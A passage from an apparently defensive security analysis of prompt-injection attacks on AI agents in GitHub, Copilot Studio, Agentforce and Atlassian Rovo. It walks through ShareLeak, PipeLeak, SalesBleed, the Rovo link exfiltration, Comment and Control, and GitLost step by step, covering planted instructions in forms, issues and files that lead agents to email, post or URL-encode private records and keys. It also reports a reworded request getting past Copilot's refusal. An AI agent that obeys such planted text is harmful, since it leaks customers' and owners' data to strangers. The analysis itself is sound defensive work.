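Noma recommends isolating agents that process outside submissions. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted by Alger, says that no workflow should be able both to pull sensitive data and to reply through a channel open to anyone. At the bicycle-hire company, one agent could be limited to reading a single new enquiry and the public price list. It would draft a reply and enter the number of bicycles, the dates and the town in fixed fields. If it obeyed Vic, it could reveal only his own enquiry and the public prices.

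This arrangement would have suited the task in ForcedLeak. To answer one lead's questions and draft an email, Agentforce needed that lead's record and some product information, but not everyone else's email addresses.

Support requests are harder, because the answer often depends on private records. If Ana asks why her invoice is wrong, the agent has to see the invoice. The agent could run with Ana's access, like the tool servers that Supabase's customers can build for their users, but only if she has signed in. An email is not enough, because senders can fake their addresses.

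The original enquiry also stays in the CRM after the first agent is done. In December, a manager may ask a more powerful agent, one with access to every customer, to review the year's enquiries, and that agent could read Vic's description. To prevent this, the company would have to give the second agent only the fixed fields, which would lose detail in the same way as tptacek's design for Supabase.

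## How GitHub changed its tool server, August 2025 to mid-2026

Strangers can submit text to a public repository as easily as to a web form, and GitHub can't prevent that without giving up public bug reports. After Invariant demonstrated an attack in May 2025, GitHub added controls to its tool server instead. A scan for secrets and a filter for hidden text work without any setup, but neither would have stopped that attack. Lockdown mode probably would have, but users have to turn it on.

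### Scanning tool calls for secrets

On 13 August 2025, GitHub's hosted server began checking the values a model fills in, such as the text of a comment, in every tool call that involves a public repository. If they contain a password, key or access token, the server blocks the call and returns an explanation with a link for going ahead anyway. The check is free. GitHub says it now also covers private repositories under the company's Advanced Security licence.

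In the May attack, the agent published private information by opening a pull request on a public repository, so the server would have scanned that call. The pull request contained the names of private repositories, a salary and a plan to move to South America. None of these is a credential, so the server would have let it through. When GitHub announced the feature, it warned that scanning doesn't stop leaks of other data.

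The scan would help an owner who had left an access token in a private file. Many tokens have a recognisable format (GitHub's classic ones start with `ghp_`), so software can find them reliably, but it can't easily tell a salary from any other number. A hijacked agent might also encode a token before posting it, as GitLab's Duo did with sales figures, and GitHub doesn't say whether the scan would catch that.

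In the same announcement, GitHub introduced tools for gists, short pieces of text that users can share without a repository. The scan covers only calls that involve repositories. GitHub warns that some channels remain unscanned but doesn't say whether gists are among them. The server doesn't load the gist tools by default.

In May 2026, GitHub also released secret scanning, which lets developers ask an agent to check their code for secrets before saving it to a repository (GitHub, 2026). This helps prevent accidental leaks, but it doesn't inspect what a hijacked agent sends out.

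The hosted server left preview on 4 September 2025. GitHub (2025) promoted the server's browser login as safer than personal access tokens, because its credentials expire quickly and renew automatically. That limits the damage from a stolen credential, but the attacker in May didn't need to steal one, because the agent used the owner's credential while it was valid.

### Removing hidden text

On 10 December 2025, GitHub announced that the server now cleans the text of issues and pull requests before passing it to the model. One filter removes invisible characters, another strips unsafe HTML, and a third deletes parts of code blocks that GitHub's website doesn't display. In an example from GitHub, a code block appears to contain only a line that prints "Hello, world!", but it also contains a hidden request for a list of the user's private repositories. The server passes on only the visible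 line.

The filters are on by default. Unlike the warnings Supabase wraps around query results, they don't depend on how the model responds, because it never receives the deleted text. They also make it more useful for a maintainer to read an issue before giving it to an agent, since both should see roughly the same text.

The issue in the May attack would have passed through unchanged, because its instructions were written in plain sentences. To remove them, a filter would have to decide which readable requests are malicious, and this issue's request to give the author more recognition looked like something a fan might write.

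### Choosing individual tools

The December release also let users load individual tools. Previously they could load only whole groups, so someone who wanted one tool for reading files and one for reading pull requests had to load 27 tools. GitHub presented the change mainly as a way to save space in the model's context. By its count, loading three to ten of the most popular tools uses 60% to 90% less space than loading the default groups.

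The setting also helps security, because the agent can't call a tool that the server doesn't offer. If the owner of the Pac-Man game had left out the tool for creating pull requests, the agent couldn't have published the private information in a pull request.

However, it is easy to leave another way for data to get out. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* shows how to exclude tools with an example that loads the pull-request group without the tools for creating and merging pull requests. GitHub calls the result "read and review tools only", but a review is text posted on a pull request, and anyone can read it if the repository is public. An outsider could open a pull request and wait for the agent to post private information in a review.

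Read-only mode is safer because it removes every tool that makes changes, even those the user has asked for by name, but it also prevents the agent from proposing fixes.

Choosing which tools to enable also doesn't restrict which repositories those tools can access. An agent needs the file-reading tool to work on the game's code, and it can use the same tool to read Jupiter Star, one of the owner's private repositories, if the credential covers it. A token limited to the game's repository would prevent that.

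### How lockdown mode decides what to show

Lockdown mode, also announced in December, keeps outsiders' text away from the agent. The server checks who wrote each item before passing it on. According to pkg.go.dev's *lockdown* (2026), part of the documentation for the server's code, an item passes if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The repository is private.
- The author currently has push access, which is permission to change the repository's code directly.
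- The author is the user whose agent is asking.
- The author is a bot on the server's trusted list.

The server returns an error when the agent tries to open an issue or pull request written by an outsider. When the agent requests comments or reviews, the server leaves out those by outsiders.

The same rule applies on the hosted server and on a copy that the user runs locally, and lockdown mode is off by default on both. Users of the hosted server turn it on by adding a header, an extra line in the client's configuration. Local users set an option when they start the program. The installation examples in the server's README don't include either setting, so someone who follows only the installation instructions gets a server with lockdown mode off. The section on lockdown mode comes near the end of the README, after a long list of tools.

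Suppose the Pac-Man repository had contained a few other items besides the attacker's issue:

| Item | Author | With lockdown mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Issue asking for details from the owner's other repositories | Attacker | Withheld |
| Issue reporting that a ghost walks through walls | Player | Withheld |
| Comment confirming the ghost problem | Another player | Withheld |
| Issue proposing a new level | Owner | Shown |
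| Comment by Copilot, GitHub's own agent | Trusted bot | Shown |

The attack would have failed when the agent tried to open the attacker's issue. This protection doesn't depend on the attacker's wording or on which model the owner uses.

However, the server also withholds the report about the ghost, because it filters text only by author. If players file most of the game's issues, an agent in lockdown mode has little to work on. GitHub acknowledges this in the documentation for its automated agent workflows, which lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the tasks for which users can turn lockdown off.

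The owner could copy a player's report into a new issue, which the server would show because the owner posted it. But if the owner copied the attacker's issue without reading it carefully, the server would show that too. GitHub Next describes a better solution in GitHub's agent workflows, where a maintainer can approve an individual issue with a label or a thumbs-up. The tool server's documentation lists no such option for lockdown mode.

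Lockdown mode therefore suits a team that wants an agent to work on issues its own members file in a public repository. It would have blocked the attack in the May demonstration, but it is a poor fit for the task in that demonstration.

### What lockdown mode may let through

GitHub says that lockdown mode shows only content from people with push access, but in June 2026 its README listed only seven operations that apply this check. They read issues, pull requests, and the comments, reviews and sub-issues attached to them. The tools that list or search issues were not among them. This could be a serious gap, because those tools return text written by users, according to the pkg.go.dev documentation for *ifc*, another part of the server. In Invariant's demonstration, the attacker's text reached the agent when it listed the issues. Before relying on lockdown mode, an owner could file a harmless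 issue from a second account without push access and check whether its text appears when the agent lists issues.

The README also leaves out the file-reading tool, which can fetch files from a pull request that nobody has accepted. An outsider could put instructions in one of those files.

Lockdown mode automatically allows content from private repositories. This makes sense if only colleagues can write in them, but some companies copy support tickets into their internal systems, as in the Zendesk and Jira attack. If a company copied tickets into a private GitHub repository, the agent could read everything customers had written in them, even in lockdown mode.

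The list of trusted bots could cause a similar problem. It now includes github-actions[bot], an account that automated workflows use to post on GitHub. If a workflow quotes an outsider's text in a comment, the server shows that text because the comment's author is trusted.

### A permission check that hid too much

In its first months, lockdown mode often hid everything in a public repository. The server checked whether an author had push access by requesting the repository's list of collaborators from GitHub. Many of the credentials that automated programs use don't have permission to read that list, and GitHub returned an empty list instead of an error, so the server treated every author as lacking push access.

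The developer dsyme reported in *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens* that this made lockdown mode "completely unusable" for a common type of automated workflow. The server also withheld what bots wrote, because they never appeared in the list of collaborators. At that time, the only exception was Copilot.

*Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) replaced the list of collaborators with a direct check of one person's permission and added github-actions[bot] to the trusted bots. The server has included the change since version 1.0.3.

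The security company Aikido rates the defect fixed in version 1.0.3 as high risk and warns that malicious users could have bypassed the filter. The code from before the repair, as copied by Glama, doesn't support this for the case dsyme reported. In that case, an empty list meant that the author had no push access, so the server withheld the text, as it also did after an error. Aikido's list of affected versions is also too broad, because it starts at 0.0.1 and the function that determines what to show didn't exist until 0.22.0.

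Lockdown mode still hides too much from some users. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), published in August, describes a test on a public repository where the tester wasn't a collaborator. The server correctly withheld an issue by an outsider, but it also withheld one by someone who appeared to be a maintainer. In both cases, GitHub had denied the tester's token access to the author's permission level.

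This is only one test with one token, but kerobbi had expected the new check to work with any token on public repositories. A filter that hides too much is safer than one that hides too little, but a contributor who can't read the maintainers' issues has little choice except to turn lockdown mode off.

### One user's identity applied to everyone

A second defect could make the server show text it should have withheld. In January 2026, GitHub began letting companies run one copy of the server for all their employees, with each request carrying the employee's own credential. The server cached the results of its lockdown checks to avoid repeating them. But it used a single cache for everyone, tied to the credential of whoever connected first.

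Suppose Mia is the first employee to connect to her company's server, and she once filed an issue in a public repository where she doesn't have push access. When Tom's agent later tries to read that issue, the server should withhold it, because Tom didn't write it and Mia can't change the repository's code. But the server still treats Mia as the person asking, so it shows Tom's agent the issue as if Tom had written it. For the same reason, it may withhold issues that Tom did write.

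The server also used Mia's credential to check authors' permissions and whether repositories were private. If her credential expired, the checks failed for everyone until somebody restarted the server. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, this broke lockdown protection for all users. Judging by the older code, though, the server withheld text when a check failed, so agents would have seen too little of it.

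The defect affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1, but only on shared servers with lockdown mode on. Developers merged the fix on 29 May 2026 and released it in version 1.1.2. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, published *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026) on 26 June. The defect has a medium CVSS severity score of 6.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the score reflects that an attack would be difficult, require some existing access and have limited effects.

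In the repair, *Lockdown mode*, kerobbi (2026) understates the bug's risk to confidentiality. kerobbi says the bug had no effect on confidentiality because cached facts, such as whether a repository is private, didn't leak between users. kerobbi also notes that each request still ran under its own user's credential, so Tom's agent couldn't read Mia's private repositories. But lockdown mode exists to keep hostile instructions away from the agent. If Mia's issue had contained such instructions, Tom's agent could have followed them and leaked Tom's private data.

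Both defects were ordinary bugs in which the server's code didn't follow its own rule. The advisory for the second includes a short program, which doesn't involve a language model, that shows two users receiving the same cache. The fix gives each request its own record of the user making it, and kerobbi added automated tests to check that users' identities stay separate.

Updating to version 1.1.2 fixes lockdown mode on shared servers, but agents that run without lockdown mode are as exposed to Invariant's attack as before.

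### Labels for untrusted and private data

By mid-2026, GitHub's server could also label its results, if the user turned this on. A label records whether the content is trusted or untrusted, and whether it is public or private. Files from a public repository are public and untrusted, for example, because outsiders can contribute to them. According to the code's documentation, issues are always untrusted, even in private repositories, which is stricter than lockdown mode. (Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the labels, describes issues in private repositories as trusted.)

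The server only supplies the labels, so the client has to track them and block unsafe calls. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version of this in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, and applies it to an attack like the one in May. The agent reads an outsider's issue, which is untrusted, and then a file from a private repository. When it tries to post something publicly, the client stops it because the session contains both untrusted and private content.

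This works even if the model has followed the attacker's instructions, and it doesn't require hiding the report about the ghost. The agent could read that report and propose a fix without interruption, as long as it didn't need to open a private repository. The labels also protect data that a token limited to one repository can leave exposed. The server marks security alerts as private even when they belong to a public repository, so an agent that had read an alert and a stranger's issue couldn't publish the alert's contents.

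The main drawback is that few users can benefit yet. Copilot CLI enforces the rules only for selected tools on GitHub's server. Clients that don't recognise the labels can still use the server but ignore the labels, so turning them on would not protect their users.

The rules can also interrupt legitimate work. If an agent searches for issues across several repositories and finds one in a private repository, the server labels the entire result private. The agent then needs the user's approval to quote even the public issues publicly. GitHub chose to label the whole result because the model receives all the issues together and could copy text from any of them.

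## November 2025 to August 2026: leaks from Copilot Studio, Agentforce and Rovo

GitHub's labels for untrusted and private data work only if the client acts on them, and other companies make many of the clients. Microsoft, Salesforce and Atlassian have more control over the agents in their own business software because each runs both the agent and its tools. Even so, between November 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported ways to extract customers' data from Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and Atlassian's Rovo using text that an outsider could have written.

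### ShareLeak: from a SharePoint form to an Outlook email

In Copilot Studio, a company can build an agent that starts work whenever somebody submits a form in SharePoint, the Microsoft product where many companies keep shared files and lists. On 24 November 2025 the start-up Capsule Security found that a stranger could use such a form to have customer data sent to an outside email address. Capsule published the attack, which it named ShareLeak, on 15 April 2026. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describe how it worked:

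1. The attacker writes instructions in the comments field of a public form.
2. The submission starts the agent, and the attacker's text enters its context (U).
3. The agent looks up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in the SharePoint lists connected to it (P).
4. The agent emails them to the attacker through Outlook (W).

According to Capsule, Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's own instructions, and the attacker had made the comment look like a system message, which developers use to give a model its standing instructions. The agent therefore had even less help in recognising the attacker's text than the agents in earlier attacks, because it lacked even the weak protection of a label marking the text as a tool result.

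Microsoft's data loss prevention, which is supposed to stop confidential data from leaving a company, didn't trigger either. The email went out through an Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. VentureBeat recommends letting such agents email only addresses inside the company, which would have stopped ShareLeak.

### Whether data still leaked after Microsoft's patch

Microsoft confirmed the problem on 5 December 2025 and patched it on 15 January 2026. A week later it published a CVE record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which numbers the weakness CVE-2026-21520 and gives it a CVSS score of 7.5. Customers didn't have to install anything, because Microsoft runs the service.

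Accounts conflict on whether patching stopped the leaks. VentureBeat's headline can be read as saying that data leaked after the patch. The news site Claw Times wrote that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", and an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database says that data leaked despite patches. But CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* reports that both companies had dealt with the issues.

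VentureBeat's article doesn't support the claim that the patch failed, because the leak it describes happened before the patch. It reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the agent's request as suspicious during Capsule's testing but the data leaked anyway, and it describes no test after 15 January. It also advises administrators to look for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January, which would be odd advice if the attack still worked in April. Claw Times, which calls the patch four months old when it was three, cites VentureBeat for the failed flag and reports no later test of its own, so there is no evidence of a leak after the patch.

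There is little evidence that the patch is robust, either. Microsoft's record doesn't describe the fix, and neither article reports that anyone tried a reworded attack afterwards. The record classes the weakness as command injection, a failure to neutralise special elements in input, which weakly suggests that Microsoft changed how form text reaches the model.

VentureBeat's search window also starts too late, because the weakness presumably existed before Capsule found it on 24 November. An administrator with older records should check those too. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, added to Microsoft's record on 24 January, lists no known exploitation.

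### PipeLeak: lead records sent by email

Capsule found a similar weakness in Agentforce and called it PipeLeak. As in ForcedLeak, Noma's attack from the previous year, an outsider puts instructions in a public lead form, and an employee later asks the agent to review the lead. The agent then retrieves other lead records with the GetLeadsInformation function and emails them to the attacker. The employee sees no sign that any data has left the company.

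Capsule showed that one form submission could release many records. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the testers hadn't reached any limit and that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM". But failing to reach a limit is weaker evidence than copying a whole database, and neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reported how many records Capsule extracted.

Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak didn't stop PipeLeak because it only removes untrusted web addresses from the answers that employees see. In PipeLeak, the agent emailed the stolen records with a tool it was allowed to use, so the theft didn't depend on a browser loading a web address.

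The equivalent for email, a list of trusted recipients, doesn't suit an agent that answers strangers. If the bicycle-hire company let Agentforce write only to the person whose enquiry it was handling, Vic would be an approved recipient because he sent the enquiry, and the agent could still send him everyone else's details. Restricting email to the company's own staff would stop the theft, but then the agent couldn't answer customers. The company would do better to limit the agent to Vic's record while it handles his enquiry.

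PromptArmor suggests another Salesforce setting, which replaces sensitive data with placeholders before the model receives it. The setting can recognise names, email addresses and phone numbers by their patterns, and administrators can mark other fields as sensitive. A hijacked model can't encode data it never received, but an agent that writes to customers needs some of the real values, and PromptArmor doesn't say whether the email tool would put them back.

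### Human confirmation for outgoing email

According to CSO Online, Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the method of sending data out "configuration-specific", because customers could have turned on a setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. This is accurate but a weak defence, since Salesforce had made approval optional, and an agent could email strangers if the setting was off.

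Paz rejected human approval as a remedy, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." But preventing this leak requires approval only for outgoing email, and the agent could still look up records and write drafts by itself. Capsule sells software that checks agents' tool calls automatically, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a remedy that doesn't need a person.

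When VentureBeat published its article, Salesforce had not issued a CVE or a public advisory for PipeLeak. A Salesforce spokesperson later said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default for email actions, according to Claw Times.

The new default is more reassuring than the claim about the specific scenario, which could mean only that Capsule's exact test no longer works. Confirmation doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording, and the default protects customers who would never have looked for the setting. The employee also has a fair chance of spotting the theft, because an email to Vic with forty other customers' phone numbers in it looks wrong.

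Vic could ask for less information, such as the price the company had offered a competitor, and that one line might pass for a normal part of a quotation. An employee who confirms emails all day is also likely to develop approval fatigue. Confirmation is still a good default for a sales team that already reads its drafts.

Exempting email that stays inside the company can be unsafe. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses another Microsoft agent, which could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside sites, so private data could leak when the user opened a message. That data could include links for downloading the user's files without logging in.

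### SalesBleed: the same form a year later

Strangers' text could still reach Agentforce despite the address list and the email confirmation. On 24 September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, another attack that began with Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form. As Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the planted instructions were to retrieve company names and deal sizes, but they could have targeted anything the agent's record-search tool could reach.

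The data again left through an image address, because the filter for untrusted addresses had gaps. According to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), the filter mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. Agentforce could show the employee a message that it had blocked some content when the request carrying the data had already gone out. This is worse than no warning, because the message gives the employee good reason to think the data is safe.

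Zenity also got data out through Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack automatically visits links in messages to prepare previews, so the agent could leak data by posting a link that contained it, without anyone clicking. Agentforce could also reply in Slack conversations without asking for confirmation or making clear who had initiated the message. An outsider could use this to send employees fake messages from an agent they trusted.

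Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. Poireault reports that Salesforce repaired the address filter on 18 August. By 21 September, Salesforce had confirmed fixes for the whole attack. Antipov writes that risky actions in Slack now need the user's confirmation by default. The email default announced in April had evidently not covered these actions.

### Rovo: a link opened with web search switched off

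Rovo is the agent built into Atlassian's products, including Jira and Confluence, where companies keep their internal documents. It can also connect to other companies' services, and it is on by default for apps on Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described how a document could make Rovo send out a company's tickets and internal pages:

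1. A user uploads a document called "Backlog Guide", which contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise the user's Jira tickets.
2. Rovo reads the document (U) and searches Jira and Confluence (P).
3. Following the instructions, it adds what it has found to the end of a web address on the attacker's site.
4. Rovo opens that address, and the attacker reads the data in the site's log (W).

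If the user later reopens the chat, it shows Rovo's suggested changes to the tickets and no trace of the theft.

The attack also worked when the organisation had switched off Rovo's web search. That setting removed the tool for finding pages but left a separate tool for opening them, so Rovo could still open any address that it had put together itself. The attack didn't need a search because the attacker had already supplied the address in the document. An administrator might reasonably expect switching off web search to block this access to the public web.

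Atlassian could remove Rovo's link-opening tool whenever an administrator turns off web search. For organisations that want web access, it could check where each address came from, much as Glean does for links in answers. Rovo would then open addresses that the user typed or a search returned, but not ones it assembled from the text of a ticket. PromptArmor found no such check. Rovo also displays images from addresses in its answers, which could leak data too, though PromptArmor didn't demonstrate a complete attack this way.

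The demonstration is less convincing as an attack by a stranger because the user has to obtain the file and upload it to Rovo. The file's title, "Backlog Guide", also gives the agent some reason to follow it when asked to organise a backlog. PromptArmor says that support tickets or material from connected services would work too, but it demonstrates only the file. The claim is plausible, since Cato had steered a different agent through a service-desk ticket in 2025. PromptArmor gives no success rate.

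PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News (2026) points out that the user still has to show Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. The label fits only the last step, in which Rovo opens the address without asking for approval.

### What Atlassian has fixed

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August. On 8 August The Hacker News could find no confirmation of a fix. An Atlassian white paper describes how the company detects prompt injection and how Rovo respects each user's permissions. Permissions don't prevent this theft because Rovo takes only data that its user is allowed to see.

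Atlassian did fix another attack on Rovo that summer, which is easy to confuse with PromptArmor's. The security company Varonis calls it RovoBlast. An attacker could put a request to Rovo in a web link, and if a signed-in employee clicked it, Rovo carried out the request as if the employee had typed it. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by loacker, describes a demonstration in which Rovo found a secret key in Confluence and sent it out in the address of a supposed image. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Varonis used Rovo's web research agent to send data out.

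In RovoBlast, the software placed the attacker's text where the user's own question belongs, so even a model that could perfectly distinguish data from commands would have obeyed it. Atlassian could therefore fix it like an ordinary bug, by stopping links like the attacker's from running the text they contain, and loacker confirmed that the fix worked. It still took eight months, from 4 November 2025 to 8 July 2026.

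The record of that repair gives no indication that Atlassian also limited the addresses Rovo may open. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later but doesn't say when it last ran its test.

Customers who don't want to rely on a fix can limit what Rovo can access. They can't remove Rovo completely, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but administrators can block its features app by app. If a company runs several Jira products on one site, Rovo's chat and search stay available until the administrator has blocked Rovo in all of them, according to The Hacker News. Varonis recommends disconnecting unused services and not giving Rovo access to legal, personnel and financial documents. This makes Rovo less useful to the people who work with those documents, but it limits what an attacker could steal if they found a new way to extract data.

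### Closing exits and changing what the agent reads

| Attack | Way in | Way out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | Outlook email | A patch that Microsoft hasn't described |
| PipeLeak | Lead form | Email | Human confirmation by default |
| SalesBleed | Lead form | Image addresses and Slack previews | Repaired address filter, and confirmation for risky Slack actions |
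| PromptArmor's attack on Rovo | Uploaded file | Opening a web address | No fix confirmed by 8 August 2026 |
| RovoBlast | Link containing a request | Opening a web address | Such links no longer run the request |

The changes that Salesforce has described all restrict the ways data can leave, and they don't rely on the model to resist the attacker. But Salesforce had to restrict images in 2025, email in April 2026 and Slack that summer, and it also had to repair the image restriction. Microsoft has had similar trouble with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. It patched a leak called EchoLeak in June 2025, and Simonovich (2026) reported three new ones in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026.

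Atlassian fixed RovoBlast by stopping links from making Rovo act at once, which was easy to do because hardly anyone needs such links. It can't block documents and tickets in the same way, since Rovo is designed to read them.

Only the ShareLeak patch may have changed how an agent treats outside text. If Microsoft now separates form entries from the agent's instructions, it has corrected a mistake. But the agent would then receive a stranger's text much as most other agents already did, with a label that may not stop the model from following instructions in that text.

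Salesforce could go further because it runs the whole system and knows which records came from a public form. If it stopped an agent that had opened such a record from reading other customers' records, the lead form would be much less useful to a thief, whether the data left through an image, an email or a Slack message. The restriction would also make it harder for employees to use the agent to compare this week's leads.

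## 2026: GitHub workflows that run an agent on new issues and comments

ShareLeak needed no help from an employee because submitting the form started the agent. Developers have set up GitHub workflows the same way, so a stranger's issue or comment can start an agent that sorts it, answers it or reviews the code that came with it. In 2026 researchers got such agents to reveal access keys and the contents of a private repository.

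### When the attacker starts the run

These agents run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system. A developer writes a workflow, a file that lists jobs and the events that start them, such as a new comment or a pull request. When one of those events occurs, GitHub runs the jobs on a temporary machine. GitHub designed Actions for predictable work such as testing code and releasing software. Microsoft (2026) pointed out in June that an agent is less predictable because it may treat ordinary language as an instruction.

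Suppose the owner of the Pac-Man game has a workflow in which an agent answers every new issue. In the May 2025 demonstration, nothing happened until the owner asked Claude to look at the issues. With the workflow, posting the attacker's issue is enough to start the agent. No permission prompt appears, and the owner may first learn what the agent did by reading its reply.

An attacker can also test an attack in advance. Anyone can read the workflow file in a public repository, including the owner's instructions to the agent, so an attacker can build a copy and try different wordings on it. Even an unreliable attack may be worth trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, twenty issues would give a 64% chance of at least one success. The owner would surely notice twenty strange issues, but the agent might have answered them all by then.

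Automation makes it easier to limit what the agent's token can access. A workflow does the same job every time, so its owner can work out once what the agent needs to read and block access to everything else.

### April 2026: keys returned in comments

Workflows often need keys, for example to pay for a model or to change the repository. On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published a method for making agents reveal these keys, which he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

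An outsider puts instructions in a pull request title, an issue or a comment. The agent reads this text as part of its task, uses its tools to collect the keys and posts them in GitHub comments, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains. Guan named the technique Comment and Control, after the command-and-control servers that criminals use to direct hijacked computers. In his account, reposted by ThreatCluster as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), he writes that many other agents in GitHub Actions work the same way.

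The agent can write stolen data into comments, where the attacker can read it, as with the ticket in Cato's Atlassian demonstration. A stolen access token can do more damage than a stolen document, which exposes only its own contents. The attacker can use the token to do whatever it permits until it expires or someone revokes it.

The agents could reach the keys because, by default, all the programs in a GitHub Actions job share one environment. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) explains that this suits predictable scripts but is dangerous with an agent, which may be able to search the machine's files and settings for credentials. It warns that a hijacked agent could then post the credentials in issues, pull requests or comments. Five weeks later, Guan's account showed that GitHub's own Copilot Agent was vulnerable to this kind of theft.

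Anthropic paid a bounty of $100 for the report of the weakness in its agent, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Microsoft, by comparison, paid Zenity $8,000 for its attack on a Copilot Studio agent. According to Claw Times, which cites The Register, none of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory. The missing CVEs matter more to users than the small bounties, because many companies check their software against lists of CVEs, and a company that relied on these lists would have received no warning about the three agents.

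Aikido had described similar attacks on GitHub and GitLab workflows in December 2025. According to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026), Aikido said they affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. This means that large companies had exposed workflows, but it doesn't show that anyone had stolen data from them.

In June 2026 Microsoft reported injection attempts in public repositories, so the threat was no longer confined to researchers' own test projects. But an attempt is much weaker evidence than a theft, because anyone can post hostile text in a public repository, and the text does nothing unless an agent reads it, follows it and has access to something worth stealing.

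### How GitHub contains the agent

GitHub was meanwhile developing GitHub Agentic Workflows, a more careful way to run such agents. It released a technical preview in February 2026, a public preview in June and the general release on 28 October, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. A developer describes a task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow with explicit limits. The developer can choose Copilot, Claude, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini as the agent.

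GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse legitimate channels. It therefore puts most of the restrictions in the software around the model. If a player reports that a ghost in the Pac-Man game walks through walls, a workflow that answers issues handles the report in roughly this way:

1. The workflow checks roles and permissions and cleans the incoming text before it starts the agent.
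2. The agent runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on the machine. A firewall limits which internet addresses it can contact.
3. The agent reads the issue and the game's code through GitHub's official tool server, with read-only access. The keys for the tool server and the model stay in separate containers, which pass on the agent's requests.
4. The agent can't post its reply. It submits a request to post one to a component called safe outputs, which holds the request until the agent has finished.
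5. Software checks whether the owner has allowed this type of change and how many the agent has requested. It also removes unwanted content, such as secrets or web addresses.
6. A separate job with permission to write posts the reply.

After the agent runs and before anything is posted, another job uses AI to look for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.

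This design defends well against Guan's attacks, because an agent can't leak a key that isn't in its container. But coding agents need many of the programs and files on the machine, so GitHub lets the container read most of the machine's file system and covers selected locations with empty folders. The agent might therefore still see a credential that a developer left in an unexpected place.

The limits on posting are less complete. An owner can allow one comment per run and ban links in it, but the comment can still contain text from any file the agent has read. Noma Security exploited this in an attack it called GitLost.

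### GitLost

Noma built its demonstration around two of its own repositories, a public one called poc and a private one called testlocal. An agentic workflow on the public repository started whenever somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and replied with a comment. Levi published the attack on 6 July 2026:

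1. An outsider opens an issue on the public repository. It looks like a follow-up by a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting, and one of its questions asks what the private repository's README contains.
2. An automation assigns the issue, which starts the workflow, and the agent reads the outsider's text (U).
3. The agent fetches the README files of both repositories (P).
4. The agent's reply, a public comment on the issue, includes the contents of both files (W).

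The attack takes the same route as Invariant's 2025 attack, except that nobody asked the agent to look at the issue. Noma published the issue and the record of the workflow run, which is good evidence that the attack worked. Levi had tried several variations, so the successful run doesn't show how reliable the attack is. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the agent, Copilot, refused the request when it appeared alone, but a reworded version got past this guardrail.

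In September, Cross reported that GitLost had no CVE and that nobody had confirmed a real theft with it.

Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue "and wait". This is true if an automation assigns new issues, as in the demonstration, but a maintainer who assigns them by hand has a chance to read each issue before the agent does. Levi also says the attack worked with other triggers. A workflow that starts as soon as an issue opens wouldn't need anyone to assign it.

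The automation may also weaken the role check. If the workflow checks only the role of whoever assigned the issue, it will check the organisation's own automation instead of the stranger who wrote the text.

The agent posted the leaked data in a public comment, so the leak was easy to see but would have been hard to undo. GitHub can email new comments to the person who opened the issue. An attacker who had turned on these emails would still have a copy even if the organisation deleted the comment a minute later.

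### What each layer did

Most of GitHub's protections had little bearing on the leak, because they address other dangers:

| Protection | What it limits | Its effect on GitLost |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept out of the agent's container | Theft of credentials | Held, but the attack took a file |
| Firewall | Contact with outside sites | None, since the comment stayed on GitHub |
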